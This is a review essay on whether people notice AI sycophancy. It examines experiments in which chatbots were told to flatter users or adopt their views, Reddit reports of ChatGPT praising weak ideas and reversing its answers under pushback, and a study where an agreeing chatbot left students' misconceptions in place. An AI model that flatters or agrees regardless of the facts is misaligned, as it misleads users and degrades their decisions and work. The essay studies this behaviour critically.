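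Knowing about imitation in general can change how people react to it without helping them notice it. In an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues (2016), which the same review describes, students read a course description and then talked to an interviewer who either copied their posture and gestures or didn't. Students who had read nothing about mimicry liked the interviewer more when he copied them. Those who had read that mimicry makes people like each other, or that it makes them dislike each other, liked him about equally either way, partly because the information made them warm to him when he didn't copy them. None of the students reported noticing the copying. Similarly, reading about sycophantic chatbots might change how people feel about assistants in general without making them better at spotting one that agrees too readily.

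### Computers that praise

Fogg and Nass tested how praise affects people who know for certain that it is empty. The flattered users knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done, yet they felt better and thought they had performed better than users who got generic feedback. They responded much as users given sincere praise did, but the experiment was small and could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

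Fogg and Nass's results suggest that flattery from a computer loses little of its effect when people recognize it as flattery. But in Eun-Ju Lee's trivia-game study, *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (2008), praise made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less inclined to follow its suggestions than purely factual comments did. Praise improved players' impressions of the computer only among women, and only when the computer used text with a cartoon character rather than synthetic speech.

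Lee (2010), in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, found the same difference between liking and belief. Players found the flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they doubted its claims more and were more likely to dismiss its answers. These doubts disappeared when players had to do a second task at the same time, which fits Campbell and Kirmani's finding that busy customers are slower to suspect a clerk.

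Lee's players may not have been thinking about anyone's motives. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, report that people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. The participants denied being polite to it, and when asked, none had considered the programmer. If Lee's players didn't think about the people behind the computer either, they may have doubted the computer because its praise seemed undeserved, rather than because they suspected it of serving somebody's interests. The participants' denials are also a reason to measure what people do with a computer's advice as well as what they say about it.

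In Lee's experiments, praise from a computer made attentive players less willing to rely on it, which weakens the suggestion that people won't suspect a flatterer with nothing to sell. A flat tone might help an assistant avoid that loss of trust, though it would make little difference with users who are too busy to become suspicious. But Lee compared praise with neutral comments on a trivia game, and a computer that adopts a user's opinion might also arouse suspicion. Testing that requires an assistant that agrees without praising, and Sun and Wang included one in their chatbot experiment.

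## An experiment that separated praise from agreement

Sun and Wang had 224 American adults each discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. The chatbot either moved towards the user's view or kept giving both sides, and it either complimented the user or kept to a neutral tone. The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether agreement without praise escapes suspicion.

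The topic had to divide people, so that the adapting agents would have both sceptics and enthusiasts to agree with. In a pretest with 101 people, 45% viewed driverless cars favourably and 40% unfavourably. Opinion was much more one-sided on climate change, social media and AI in healthcare.

### The four agents

All four agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and had the same background articles on driverless cars, but their hidden instructions differed. The two adapting agents had to begin with a balanced view. Once the user expressed a strong position, they had to support it with information, even if it was biased or uninformed, and avoid counterarguments. The two steady agents had to acknowledge the user's opinion but always present both pros and cons.

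The complimentary agents used warm, enthusiastic language such as "I'm so glad you brought that up". The neutral agents had to avoid warmth, apologies, hedging and even "please" and "thank you". In a sample conversation, the complimentary steady agent praises a user while keeping its position. When the user brings up hacking, it calls this a thoughtful point and then explains that carmakers are investing heavily in security.

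After the conversation, users rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the chatbot's responses felt artificial, that its messages seemed insincere and that it was "pretending something just to please its users". Sun and Wang reversed these scores, so a higher number means that the chatbot seemed more authentic. They also measured cognitive trust (believing that the chatbot is reliable and knows its subject), affective trust (feeling attached to it and expecting it to respond caringly) and the intention to use it again.

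### Authenticity and trust

Average authenticity ratings came out as follows.

| Agent's position | With compliments | In a neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the user | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Stayed balanced | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Adapting to the user made a complimentary agent seem 0.48 points less authentic and a neutral agent seem 0.38 points more authentic. The effect of adapting therefore depended on tone, which is called an interaction (F(1,217) = 4.58, p = .033). If tone made no difference to this effect, chance would produce an interaction at least this large about 3% of the time. Averaged over both tones, adapting had almost no effect on how authentic the agent seemed (p = .81), although Sun and Wang had suggested that it might make an agent seem insincere.

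They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third, to see how these differences carried over to trust. Compliments made the adapting agent seem less authentic and the steady agent seem more authentic. The resulting effects on cognitive trust differed by an estimated 0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.37, which barely excludes zero. Affective trust and the intention to use the chatbot again followed the same pattern. But users rated authenticity and trust after the same conversation, so someone who disliked the chatbot could have rated it lower on both.

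### Less resistance to being pushed

Agreement also gives people nothing to resist, whether or not it seems authentic. People tend to resist when they feel that someone is trying to control what they think or do, a reaction that the psychologist Jack Brehm named psychological reactance in 1966. An enthusiast who keeps hearing about software failures may feel pushed, get annoyed and start looking for flaws in the argument.

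Sun and Wang measured reactance by asking users how irritated, angry, annoyed and disturbed they felt, and whether they had found themselves looking for flaws in the responses. Users of the adapting agents scored lower than users of the steady agents (2.09 against 2.75, p = .004). By lowering reactance, adapting raised cognitive trust by an estimated 0.25 points and the intention to use the chatbot again by 0.15. It had no detectable effect on affective trust (the estimate was −0.01 and the interval included zero), although Sun and Wang treat their prediction about trust as confirmed.

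Adapting therefore has two opposing effects on trust in a complimentary agent. If the 0.16-point difference in cognitive trust between the two tones is divided in proportion to the authenticity gaps of 0.48 and 0.38, adapting lowered trust in the complimentary agent by roughly 0.09 points through lower authenticity. That is well below the 0.25 points by which adapting raised trust on average through lower reactance. The estimates come from separate analyses, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a proper total, but they offer little reason to think that agreeing lowered trust overall, even in the complimentary agent.

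Naveed and Fain (2026) found a larger gap between agreeable and independent agents in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, where 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week. Their "objective" agent was told to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate, while remaining respectful. Users rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for an agent told to put agreement ahead of accuracy. They also trusted it less than the same model without special instructions (3.73 against 4.26). Reactance would predict these results, but Naveed and Fain note that they didn't vary agreement and tone independently, so users may have disliked how the agent disagreed.

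### A threshold of suspicion

Sun and Wang explain the interaction by proposing that signs of ingratiation add up until they pass a threshold of suspicion. A user can take a compliment alone as politeness, or a shift in position alone as open-mindedness. When an agent does both, she has more trouble finding an innocent explanation and starts to suspect that it is trying to please her. In terms of persuasion knowledge, the combination brings an ulterior motive to mind where either behavior alone might not.

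This explains why the complimentary adapting agent seemed less authentic than the complimentary steady one, but not why the neutral steady agent scored so low. That agent neither complimented users nor adapted to them, so they had no reason to suspect it of ingratiation. Yet they rated it 3.71, only 0.16 points above the agent that did both, and chance could easily produce a gap that small.

The neutral steady agent may have seemed artificial because it was a poor conversationalist. In the sample transcript, a user says that driverless cars have incredible potential, and the agent replies with a paragraph on regulatory frameworks, infrastructure and job displacement. Responding to the user with either agreement or warmth might have made it seem less artificial. If so, the neutral adapting agent's higher score reflects the steady agent's poor conversation as much as any special effect of quiet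 agreement.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) offers better support for a threshold. About 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI reply that ranged from critical to gushing. Readers rated the replies as more sycophantic at each level, and the ratings rose especially sharply between polite support and strong approval. Trust rose as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell when they became strongly approving. But the strongly approving replies also took the user's side more firmly, so either the praise or the one-sidedness could have lowered trust.

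Naveed and Fain found no such fall. An agent told to agree with and validate users regardless of the facts scored no worse than the ordinary model on trust, respect or satisfaction. If users become suspicious once ingratiation passes a threshold, that many signs of it should have made them suspicious. The results may differ from Yu and Rau's because Naveed and Fain's participants were discussing their own opinions, whereas Yu and Rau's were reading about other people's disputes. Bystanders were also quicker than customers to suspect a flattering sales clerk. The ordinary model was also fairly sycophantic, matching the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of test questions, so participants may have seen little difference between the two.

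### What the users wrote

Sun and Wang invited users to write their thoughts about the chatbot. Among those who had talked to the complimentary adapting agent, 26 expressed scepticism, which is nearly half if the four groups were about the same size. A 24-year-old man compared the agent to a "yes man" whom people don't take seriously. A 34-year-old woman complained that it agreed with everything she said but added little to support or counter her arguments. Her objection would also apply to an agent that agreed in a neutral tone without adding anything of substance.

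Some users of the neutral adapting agent credited their own arguments for its agreement. A 26-year-old man wrote that the bot seemed to be agreeing with him, but he didn't think it was programmed to. He explained, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". A 22-year-old man thought it was fine for an AI to adjust if the user had valid arguments. That is right as a general rule, but this agent had instructions to support uninformed opinions as well.

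The 26-year-old noticed the chatbot's agreement but misjudged its cause, as one would expect if compliments make users think about a chatbot's motive, while a neutral tone leads them to focus on their own arguments. But a few quotations can't show how common his reaction was. The questionnaire may also have shaped the comments, because it included questions about whether the chatbot adjusted its opinions to match the user's. Anyone who answered these before writing would have had sycophancy in mind.

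Compliments didn't put people off when the agent held its position. A 69-year-old man found this version of the agent warm and personable, and liked how its valid points "pleasantly countered my statements". His reaction suggests that warmth can make an assistant's disagreement easier to take.

### Did users miss the shift?

In *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), a University of Florida article about the experiment, Sun says that people often recognise excessive flattery but subtle adaptation in a neutral tone is much harder to detect. The article adds that the shifts became much less noticeable without compliments. The authenticity ratings don't establish this, because a user can notice a shift and think well of the agent for it.

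Sun and Wang did measure noticing more directly, by asking users to rate whether the chatbot's stance seemed to change with their inputs, whether it appeared to adjust its opinions to match theirs and whether it became more aligned with them as they talked. The average was 4.58 out of 7 for the adapting agents and 4.01 for the steady ones (p = .035). Users therefore noticed the adaptation to some extent, but individual ratings varied so much that the two groups overlapped heavily. Assuming roughly bell-shaped ratings, a random user of an adapting agent would have given a higher rating than a random user of a steady one only about 59% of the time. The steady agents' users averaged almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so some of them apparently thought that an agent instructed to stay balanced was moving toward their view.

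These averages combine the complimentary and neutral agents, so they can't show whether a neutral tone made the shift harder to notice. Users of the neutral agent may have missed the shift, or they may have noticed it as often as other users and taken it as a compliment to their arguments.

Users also had a better chance of noticing the shift than they would in many real conversations, because the adapting agents were told to start with a balanced view. Not every agent followed this instruction closely. In its sample conversation with an enthusiast, the neutral adapting agent says in its first reply that it will examine both benefits and challenges, but then lists only benefits. The complimentary agent's first reply to a sceptic includes evidence in favour of driverless cars, which the agent later drops. If these conversations are typical, users of the neutral agent had less of a shift to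 notice, and the difference in authenticity reflects how the agents changed position as well as how they spoke.

### Compliments, warmth and formality

Tone itself is hard to interpret because one of the reported figures is probably wrong. When Sun and Wang checked whether users had noticed the difference between complimentary and neutral agents, the averages were 4.97 and 4.81. They report that this gap was significant, but a gap that small normally would not be. An earlier draft of their paper gives 4.81 for both groups, which also suggests a misprint.

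Other measurements suggest that users did feel a difference. In a pretest with 98 people, the warmer agents scored 5.22 and the cooler ones 4.52. In the main experiment, users felt a stronger sense of human contact with the complimentary agents (4.10 against 3.56), which was associated with greater trust. So even if the compliments aroused some suspicion, they or the warmth that came with them also had a benefit.

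But these questions were about whether the chatbot seemed warm, empathetic or personal, not whether it had complimented the user. The earlier draft calls the whole factor "friendliness". The neutral agents also had instructions to use authoritative language, act like machines and avoid softening phrases, so they differed from the complimentary ones in more than praise. Sounding expert might help an agent seem authentic when it agrees, whether or not avoiding compliments also helps. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test an agent that is warm and polite but never praises the user, which is also closer to how many assistants behave.

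### How firm the result is

The interaction is small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in authenticity ratings that the other factors leave unexplained. Sun and Wang calculated that 128 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized interaction, but the one they found is a little over half that size. If the true effect is that small, an experiment with 224 people would detect it only slightly more than half the time. They had also asked how tone and adaptation would combine without predicting a direction, so the experiment did not test the threshold explanation with a prediction that could easily have failed.

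Judging by the reported standard errors, neither half of the pattern reaches the usual threshold for significance by itself, which is a difference of about twice the standard error. The 0.48-point drop for complimentary agents is about 1.7 times its standard error, and the 0.38-point rise for neutral agents is about 1.3 times. The evidence that tone changes the effect of adapting is therefore stronger than the evidence that adapting makes a neutral agent seem more authentic, yet the second claim is what makes quiet agreement look especially worrying.

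On average, attitudes to driverless cars didn't change after the conversations with any of the agents. Most people's ratings moved by no more than a point, which is unsurprising because sessions averaged 5.8 minutes, including the questionnaire. But the average could also hide an effect. Sun and Wang scored attitudes from negative to positive, so an agent that made sceptics more sceptical and enthusiasts keener could leave the average unchanged. The rate at which people's existing views were reinforced would be more informative, but the paper gives it as 67.9% in the text and 72.9% in a table.

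Discounting remains untested because Sun and Wang didn't ask how confident people were in their opinions before and after the conversation. Naveed and Fain did ask, and people's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective agent and 3.6% of those with the ordinary model, though average changes in confidence did not differ reliably between agents. Their agents also differed in tone, so their results don't show whether a flat tone makes agreement more convincing.

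### Follow-up work

The closest follow-up so far tested simulated users instead of people. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When AI Flatters Too Much*, Hu (2026) reused Sun and Wang's prompts with 128 simulated users aged 18 to 25, whose opinions and answers came from a language model. Hu compared only two agents, one that complimented users and adapted to their views and a neutral one that kept its position. The simulated users found the complimentary agent more trustworthy, but their trust and opinions did not differ significantly between the agents. Since praise and agreement changed together, the comparison couldn't separate their effects, and a language model's answers are poor evidence of what people would notice.

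Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave an affirming agent and an impartial one the same instructions on tone and style, and changed only how each responded to the user's views. In one of their five preregistered studies, 391 people discussed a personal problem. Those with the affirming agent felt they received considerably more emotional support and recognition of their strengths, but no more practical help. In another, 500 people tried affirming, impartial and challenging agents without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the affirming one.

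People can evidently be drawn to an agreeable assistant even when they aren't told that it is agreeable and it isn't instructed to be warmer. But identical instructions on tone don't rule out praise. An agent that affirms someone's reasoning will often call it good, and users felt that this one recognised their strengths, which suggests that it praised their reasoning. It was therefore probably more flattering than the neutral adapting agent in the driverless-car experiment.

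A larger experiment gives some reason to doubt that tone matters so much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read advice written in either a human-like or a machine-like style. Sycophantic advice in either style left them more convinced that they were in the right.

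## What people point to when they call a chatbot sycophantic

Sun and Wang fixed their chatbots' behaviour in advance, and users' ratings don't show which features of a reply they were reacting to. Better evidence comes from people who read other users' conversations and described the chatbot, and from people who complained online that a chatbot was flattering them.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) set out to measure sycophancy in conversations with no right answer, such as those about moral dilemmas or personal problems. They used research papers and dictionary definitions to identify nine possible components of sycophancy, including agreement, deference, hedging and inauthenticity, and wrote 30 statements to cover them. Across three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else, then rated how well statements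 from this set described the chatbot.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Suppose readers who think a chatbot flattered its user also tend to think it was eager to please, but their ratings of whether it disagreed with the user follow a different pattern. Then the statements about flattery and eagerness probably reflect one impression, and the statement about disagreement another.

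Eight statements remained, in three groups. Uncritical agreement covers whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and, scored in reverse, whether it disagreed with the user's points or questioned the user's assumptions. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces. Excitement covers enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user. These impressions overlap. In the second study, agreement and obsequiousness had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. But in the third study, a model that treated all eight statements as measuring a single impression fitted the ratings significantly worse than a model with three.

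The scale leaves out statements about sincerity and naturalness because readers' answers to them had no consistent relation to their other answers. Sun and Wang's authenticity score uses much the same kind of statements, so the scale can't directly confirm or refute their result.

### Agreement that readers saw and didn't mind

In their second and third studies, Rehani and colleagues instructed one chatbot to agree and flatter and another to challenge the user. Readers in the second study rated the agreeable chatbot 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement and the challenging one 2.70. That gap of 2.17 standard deviations is very large for a psychology experiment. A random reader of the agreeable chatbot would give a higher rating than a random reader of the challenging one about 94% of the time, by the same rough calculation that gave 59% for Sun and Wang's users.

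The two chatbots also differed greatly in obsequiousness (d = 1.85) but much less in excitement (d = 0.46), because readers found even the challenging one enthusiastic.

Readers who saw a lot of agreement did not think worse of the chatbot for it. The table gives the correlation between each impression and readers' other judgements, with the second study's figure before the third's.

| Judgement of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
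|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Quality of its information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Intention to use it | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Empathy | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Readers who saw more obsequiousness in the chatbot trusted it less, rated its information as worse and were less inclined to use it. Seeing more agreement had no clear relation to any of these, but readers who did see more agreement found the chatbot more empathetic.

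Agreement may have a small positive association with trust, despite the near-zero correlation between them. Readers who saw more agreement also tended to see more obsequiousness, and those who saw more obsequiousness tended to be less trusting. The published correlations imply that, among readers who saw equal amounts of obsequiousness, agreement and trust correlated positively, at about 0.19 in the second study and 0.23 in the third. Controlling for excitement as well lowers these to about 0.18 and 0.14. These correlations are weak, but we would expect negative ones if agreement by itself made readers wary.

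None of this shows what causes trust. Someone who already distrusted a chatbot for another reason might describe its ordinary politeness as flattery. Readers who sided with the user might also trust a chatbot that agreed, while those who thought the user was in the wrong might distrust it, and the two reactions could cancel out. The largest gap is that the instructions changed agreement and flattery together, so no chatbot in the studies was designed to agree wholeheartedly in a flat tone. Rehani and colleagues suggest building chatbots that are high on one of the three impressions and low on the other two, which would fill this gap.

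### Supporting a view and following it

These results count against the simplest version of the claim under test, that people can't see agreement unless praise comes with it. When asked about agreement, readers told the two chatbots apart by it at least as well as by flattery. The results fit better with the idea that people see the agreement but find nothing wrong with it because it looks like an ordinary opinion. The failure would then lie in how people explain the agreement or how much weight they give it.

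But it is easier to see that a chatbot supports someone's view than to notice that its position follows theirs. Readers could see the support in the transcript. To tell whether the chatbot's position followed the user's, they would also have needed a conversation with a user who held the opposite view, and none of the eight statements concerns that. An honest adviser who agreed with a sensible person would also score high on "uncritical agreement". That alone could explain why the score had so little to do with trust. Rehani and colleagues also point out that agreement can be appropriate or inappropriate depending on the context.

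The readers' task was also easier because they had to tell an assistant that agrees from one that argues back, which takes little skill. Sun and Wang's users had a harder task because the steady agents didn't argue back. The gap between 94% and 59% therefore partly reflects how much the chatbots differed from each other, as well as any difference between reading a conversation and taking part in one.

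Readers had nothing at stake, and bystanders tend to suspect a flatterer sooner than the target does. People discussing their own views were no harsher on agreement. In a separate test on factual questions, repeated pushback reduced the accuracy of Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic agent to 8.7%, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model. Yet the people who discussed policies with that agent trusted it no less. Naveed and Fain did not ask them whether it agreed too readily, so they may not have noticed its agreeableness, or they may have noticed and not minded.

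Yu and Rau's questionnaire asked readers to rate whether the assistant would have agreed with them even if they had clearly been in the wrong, whether its praise felt exaggerated, and whether it was "just telling me what I wanted to hear". All six statements formed a single group, with no separation between praise and agreement.

Readers saw only one reply, so they had to guess how the assistant would have treated someone in the wrong. They may have judged by its praise, which would leave them little evidence when an assistant agrees without praise. But they could equally have judged by how one-sided the replies were, which rose along with the praise. The type of conflict also mattered. Trust fell more visibly with strong approval in work conflicts than in some personal ones, and in personal relationship conflicts readers found the most gushing replies warmer than the merely approving ones.

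Specialists count quiet agreement as sycophantic when they know it is happening. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Behaviours that favoured the user's position averaged 1.13 when explicit and 1.20 when implicit, as when a model selects information to support the user's opinion. Subtle deference to the user as a person, such as a respectful tone or softened feedback, averaged only 0.14.

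However, the researchers did not have to detect anything, because they already knew from the description that the model was choosing its information to suit the user. A user can't see this. The researchers also disagreed a good deal about which behaviours qualify, even though 94.3% of them considered sycophancy a significant problem. Two users who call a chatbot "sycophantic" may well have noticed different things too.

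### Cues and tests on Reddit

People who post on Reddit choose what to look for themselves, without a questionnaire's list. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users from r/ChatGPT, a community with 11.2 million members, covering July to December 2025. They found the material with 73 search terms, removed irrelevant posts by hand and sorted what people described into themes.

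Stock praise was one of the cues that users recognised from the chatbot's text alone. They listed openings such as "Perfect", "Fantastic" and "Absolutely phenomenal question", and complained that the chatbot called their ideas smart or important regardless of quality. Some also took closing offers that began "Would you like me to..." as a sign of people-pleasing. Such offers are neither praise nor agreement, so users evidently define sycophancy more broadly than researchers do.

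Outsiders can recognise excessive praise without training, though not perfectly. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave two experienced American schoolteachers a definition of praise and asked them which replies contained too much of it. The teachers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the excessive praise was for the user's work, such as calling an argument strong and nuanced, rather than for the user's intelligence or effort. Praise for the work is close to agreement, and a user who thinks her argument is strong may read it as a fair assessment.

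Users can also see agreement in a chatbot's replies. One Reddit user noticed that ChatGPT told him he was correct whenever he pushed back, although he knew he wasn't always correct. Others noticed that it reversed its earlier answers on subjects from dental care to cars. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 12 of 24 people described similar experiences when researchers asked about overly agreeable chatbots they had used in everyday life. But chatbots can also give different answers to the same question by chance, so a reversal may suggest sycophancy but doesn't prove it.

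An assistant can also take the user's side more strongly than the user does. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), which drew on the same Reddit material, describes a user who wanted help with an email dismissing a colleague. ChatGPT cast the colleague as a villain and added a rousing paragraph about leading the team into a new future. The user had never thought of the colleague that way, and so could see the exaggeration. If ChatGPT had only matched the user's own view, there would have been no such mismatch.

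Other people relied on what they already knew. Someone who knows that an essay is mediocre, or that a question is routine, can tell that the compliments are too generous. This is harder when the user doesn't yet understand the problem. Noshin and Sultana quote a user who asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a co-worker. ChatGPT replied that the user's feelings were completely justified and that raising the issue had been brave. The user later concluded that the conflict was minor and that following ChatGPT's advice would have made it worse. Although the reply contained lavish praise, the user's account is based on what they came to understand about the co-worker.

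Some users went beyond noticing cues and ran deliberate tests, which produce evidence that an ordinary conversation wouldn't contain. One start-up founder gave ChatGPT weak business logic and found that it supported every suggestion. Such a test should readily expose excessive praise, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models barely adjust their praise to what the user deserves. Between the least and most deserving tenth of cases, deserved praise rose nearly 200-fold, while GPT-5.4's praise rose only about fourfold. The test is less conclusive about agreement, since a chatbot may endorse a bad plan because it fails to detect the plan's flaws.

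Comparing chatbots has a similar weakness. Some users found Claude or Gemini criticised what ChatGPT had praised, and others thought newer versions of ChatGPT were more agreeable than older ones. These differences show that one model is more generous than another, but the more generous model might be just as generous to a user with the opposite opinion.

Posing as somebody else comes closer to a proper paired test, because the model stays the same while the supposed user changes. Asking a question in both a leading and a neutral form also comes closer. One user compared asking whether bananas are an allergen, after mentioning feeling unwell, with asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general, and expected warnings from the first version and a balanced answer from the second. But these two versions ask for different information, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of an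 opinion.

The Reddit evidence gives the claim qualified support. Users could spot stock praise in a single reply, but they usually needed a contradiction, outside knowledge or a second conversation to notice agreement.

The posts can't show how common either experience is. Noshin and colleagues estimated how much of the discussion concerned some themes, such as custom instructions to make the chatbot less sycophantic (about 8%), but gave no figures for the methods of detection. People who post about sycophancy have also already noticed something, and Reddit's users are younger and more technically minded than the public. The search terms may also have tilted the sample towards praise. They include "flattery", "compliments" and "praise", along with "agreeableness" and "uncritical", but not everyday phrases such as "yes man" or "agrees with everything". A complaint in those words would probably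 have entered the sample only if its discussion matched another term.

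## Novices who could not tell two chatbots apart

Reddit posts can't show how many users notice nothing, so to find out, researchers have to control the chatbot's behavior and then question everyone who used it. For *Invisible Saboteurs*, Jessica Bo and colleagues recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student tried to fix two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that agreed with mistaken ideas and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The researchers didn't tell the students that the chatbots differed.

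### Two chatbots with the same information

One program trained a model to identify high earners, and the other trained a model to identify good wines. Each program contained four planted errors. For instance, the income program's training data had ten low earners for every high earner, so its model could look accurate while missing most of the high earners.

Both chatbots relied on a separate language model in the background, which compared each student question with a list of the planted errors and likely student misconceptions. It then listed what the student seemed to believe and had misunderstood. In one example, it inferred that a student had ruled out overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the training data so closely that a model does badly on new data. The student had reasoned that the dataset was large and had only six features (the facts recorded about each person). The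 model's output included a note that overfitting could still happen, especially in a complex model.

The chatbot then received the list of misunderstandings, but not the list of planted errors. With that list, GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model behind both chatbots, tended to correct students without being told to, and the researchers added no instruction to correct them to the correcting chatbot's prompt. They told the agreeing chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, to suggest solutions that fitted those beliefs, and never to hint at a better answer.

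The researchers wanted the chatbots to be alike in other respects, so they tested both on 80 questions that contained a misconception and 80 open-ended ones, and used another language model to judge the replies. On the questions with a misconception, the judge rated the agreeing chatbot more validating 90% of the time and the correcting one more accurate 68% of the time. On the open-ended questions, the chatbots did not differ significantly in either respect. The researchers were less successful in matching tone, since replies to the questions with a misconception differed significantly in both positive and negative sentiment on an automatic measure.

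### From a wrong hunch to wasted work

One of the planted errors in the wine program was too much regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. The penalty was so strong that the model was too simple to learn the patterns in the data. The researchers expected some students to think the model was overfitting and needed a stronger penalty. The correcting chatbot was supposed to tell these students to weaken the penalty. The agreeing chatbot was supposed to tell them they were right and give them code to strengthen it, which would make the model even simpler.

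One student working on the wine program with the agreeing chatbot asked a question based on a misconception. The chatbot confirmed the misconception and supplied code that was irrelevant to the real errors. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more exchanges trying and failing to get the code to run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

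Correction didn't always work either. Another student told the correcting chatbot that the income model probably wasn't overfitting because it had only six features. The chatbot explained why this was wrong, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

### What the agreement cost

Bo and colleagues scored each repaired model on how many of the high earners or good wines it found and how many of its picks were correct. They expressed the improvement as a percentage of what fixing all the planted errors would achieve. Students averaged 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeing one (p = .003). The 4.8% improvement isn't reliably different from zero, and the results varied so widely that some students must have made their models worse.

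In a quiz before and after each session, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers reversed the ratings of false statements, so that confidence in a correct belief always counted as positive, and averaged the ratings. This confidence-weighted accuracy rose significantly with the correcting chatbot but not with the agreeing one. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the correcting chatbot mainly helped by shifting students' confidence towards the truth.

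Students' wrong beliefs improved significantly with the correcting chatbot and did not change significantly with the agreeing one. The researchers conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but these results fit the more modest claim that the agreeing chatbot left misconceptions in place. If students had fully trusted its agreement, they should have become more confident in their mistakes. However, extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat a quiz, which could have hidden some reinforcement.

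The effect also depended on how often students used chatbots in everyday life. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that, compared with the correcting chatbot, the agreeing one lowered final confidence-weighted accuracy by about 22 points among less frequent users but only about 4 points among frequent users.

Students asked mistaken questions about as often with one chatbot as with the other, and relied on their advice to a similar extent. But they spent significantly more time over-relying on the agreeing chatbot, meaning they made wrong changes to the program because it recommended them (p = .0004). One of the two people who classified the students' work had also designed the experiment and run the sessions, so that person's expectations could have influenced this result.

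### Who noticed a difference

After both sessions, an interviewer asked the students to describe any differences between the chatbots. Seven of the 24 named something related to sycophancy. Three of them mentioned agreeableness, two said a chatbot reinforced their ideas, and two mentioned a lack of alternatives. Another five noticed something else, such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed no difference. The paper's introduction reports that 71% detected no differences, but that figure includes the five who noticed something else.

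These students had an advantage over most users because they had also used a chatbot that agreed less readily. But they used it on a different program, so they never saw both chatbots answer the same question. A machine-learning expert compared the two chatbots' answers to 15 mistaken questions, and judged the agreeing chatbot more validating about three-quarters of the time and the correcting one more validating almost never. The difference was evidently much easier to see with the replies side by side.

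Some of the seven may have noticed the agreement only by comparing the two chatbots, after it had already caused them problems. They included the student who had struggled with irrelevant code and another who had repeatedly followed the agreeing chatbot's bad advice.

Students' ratings of the two chatbots did not differ significantly on helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. But they rated the correcting chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas (p = .02), and reported more improvement in their model and more engagement in the task after using it (both p = .04). A chatbot that only agrees offers few alternatives, so some students may have noticed an effect of the agreement without identifying the cause.

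The evidence for this is weak, because students rated eight statements and the reported p-values appear to be uncorrected. None of the three differences would remain significant after the correction for multiple tests that the researchers applied to the quiz. The similar ratings for helpfulness and reliability also do not show that students found the chatbots equally good, because the sample was only chosen to be large enough to detect medium-sized differences and could easily have missed smaller ones.

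### Why the others missed it

Some students were too absorbed in the task to tell the chatbots apart. One said the chatbots had seemed the same, and that when you are "stuck in your head" you keep going down the same path without noticing. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem among 34 people who were shown pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Those who focused on whether a reply answered the question often paid little attention to how it did so. They were only reading, whereas Bo's students were also trying to fix a program. Busy shoppers were likewise slower to suspect a flattering clerk.

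Students also lacked the knowledge to check the advice. One said that wrong information is easy to spot if you know the field well, but that it was hard to spot in this experiment. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this difficulty in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, using a chatbot with planted factual errors. The 177 participants were learning statistics, could consult a textbook or search the web, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. Yet they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors answered 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

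Some of these learners saw no need to check an answer unless it conflicted with what they already believed. That habit is particularly unhelpful with a sycophantic chatbot, because an answer that follows the user's misconception won't conflict with it. The habit may even lead people to question the chatbot that is right, as the student did who rejected the correct advice about overfitting.

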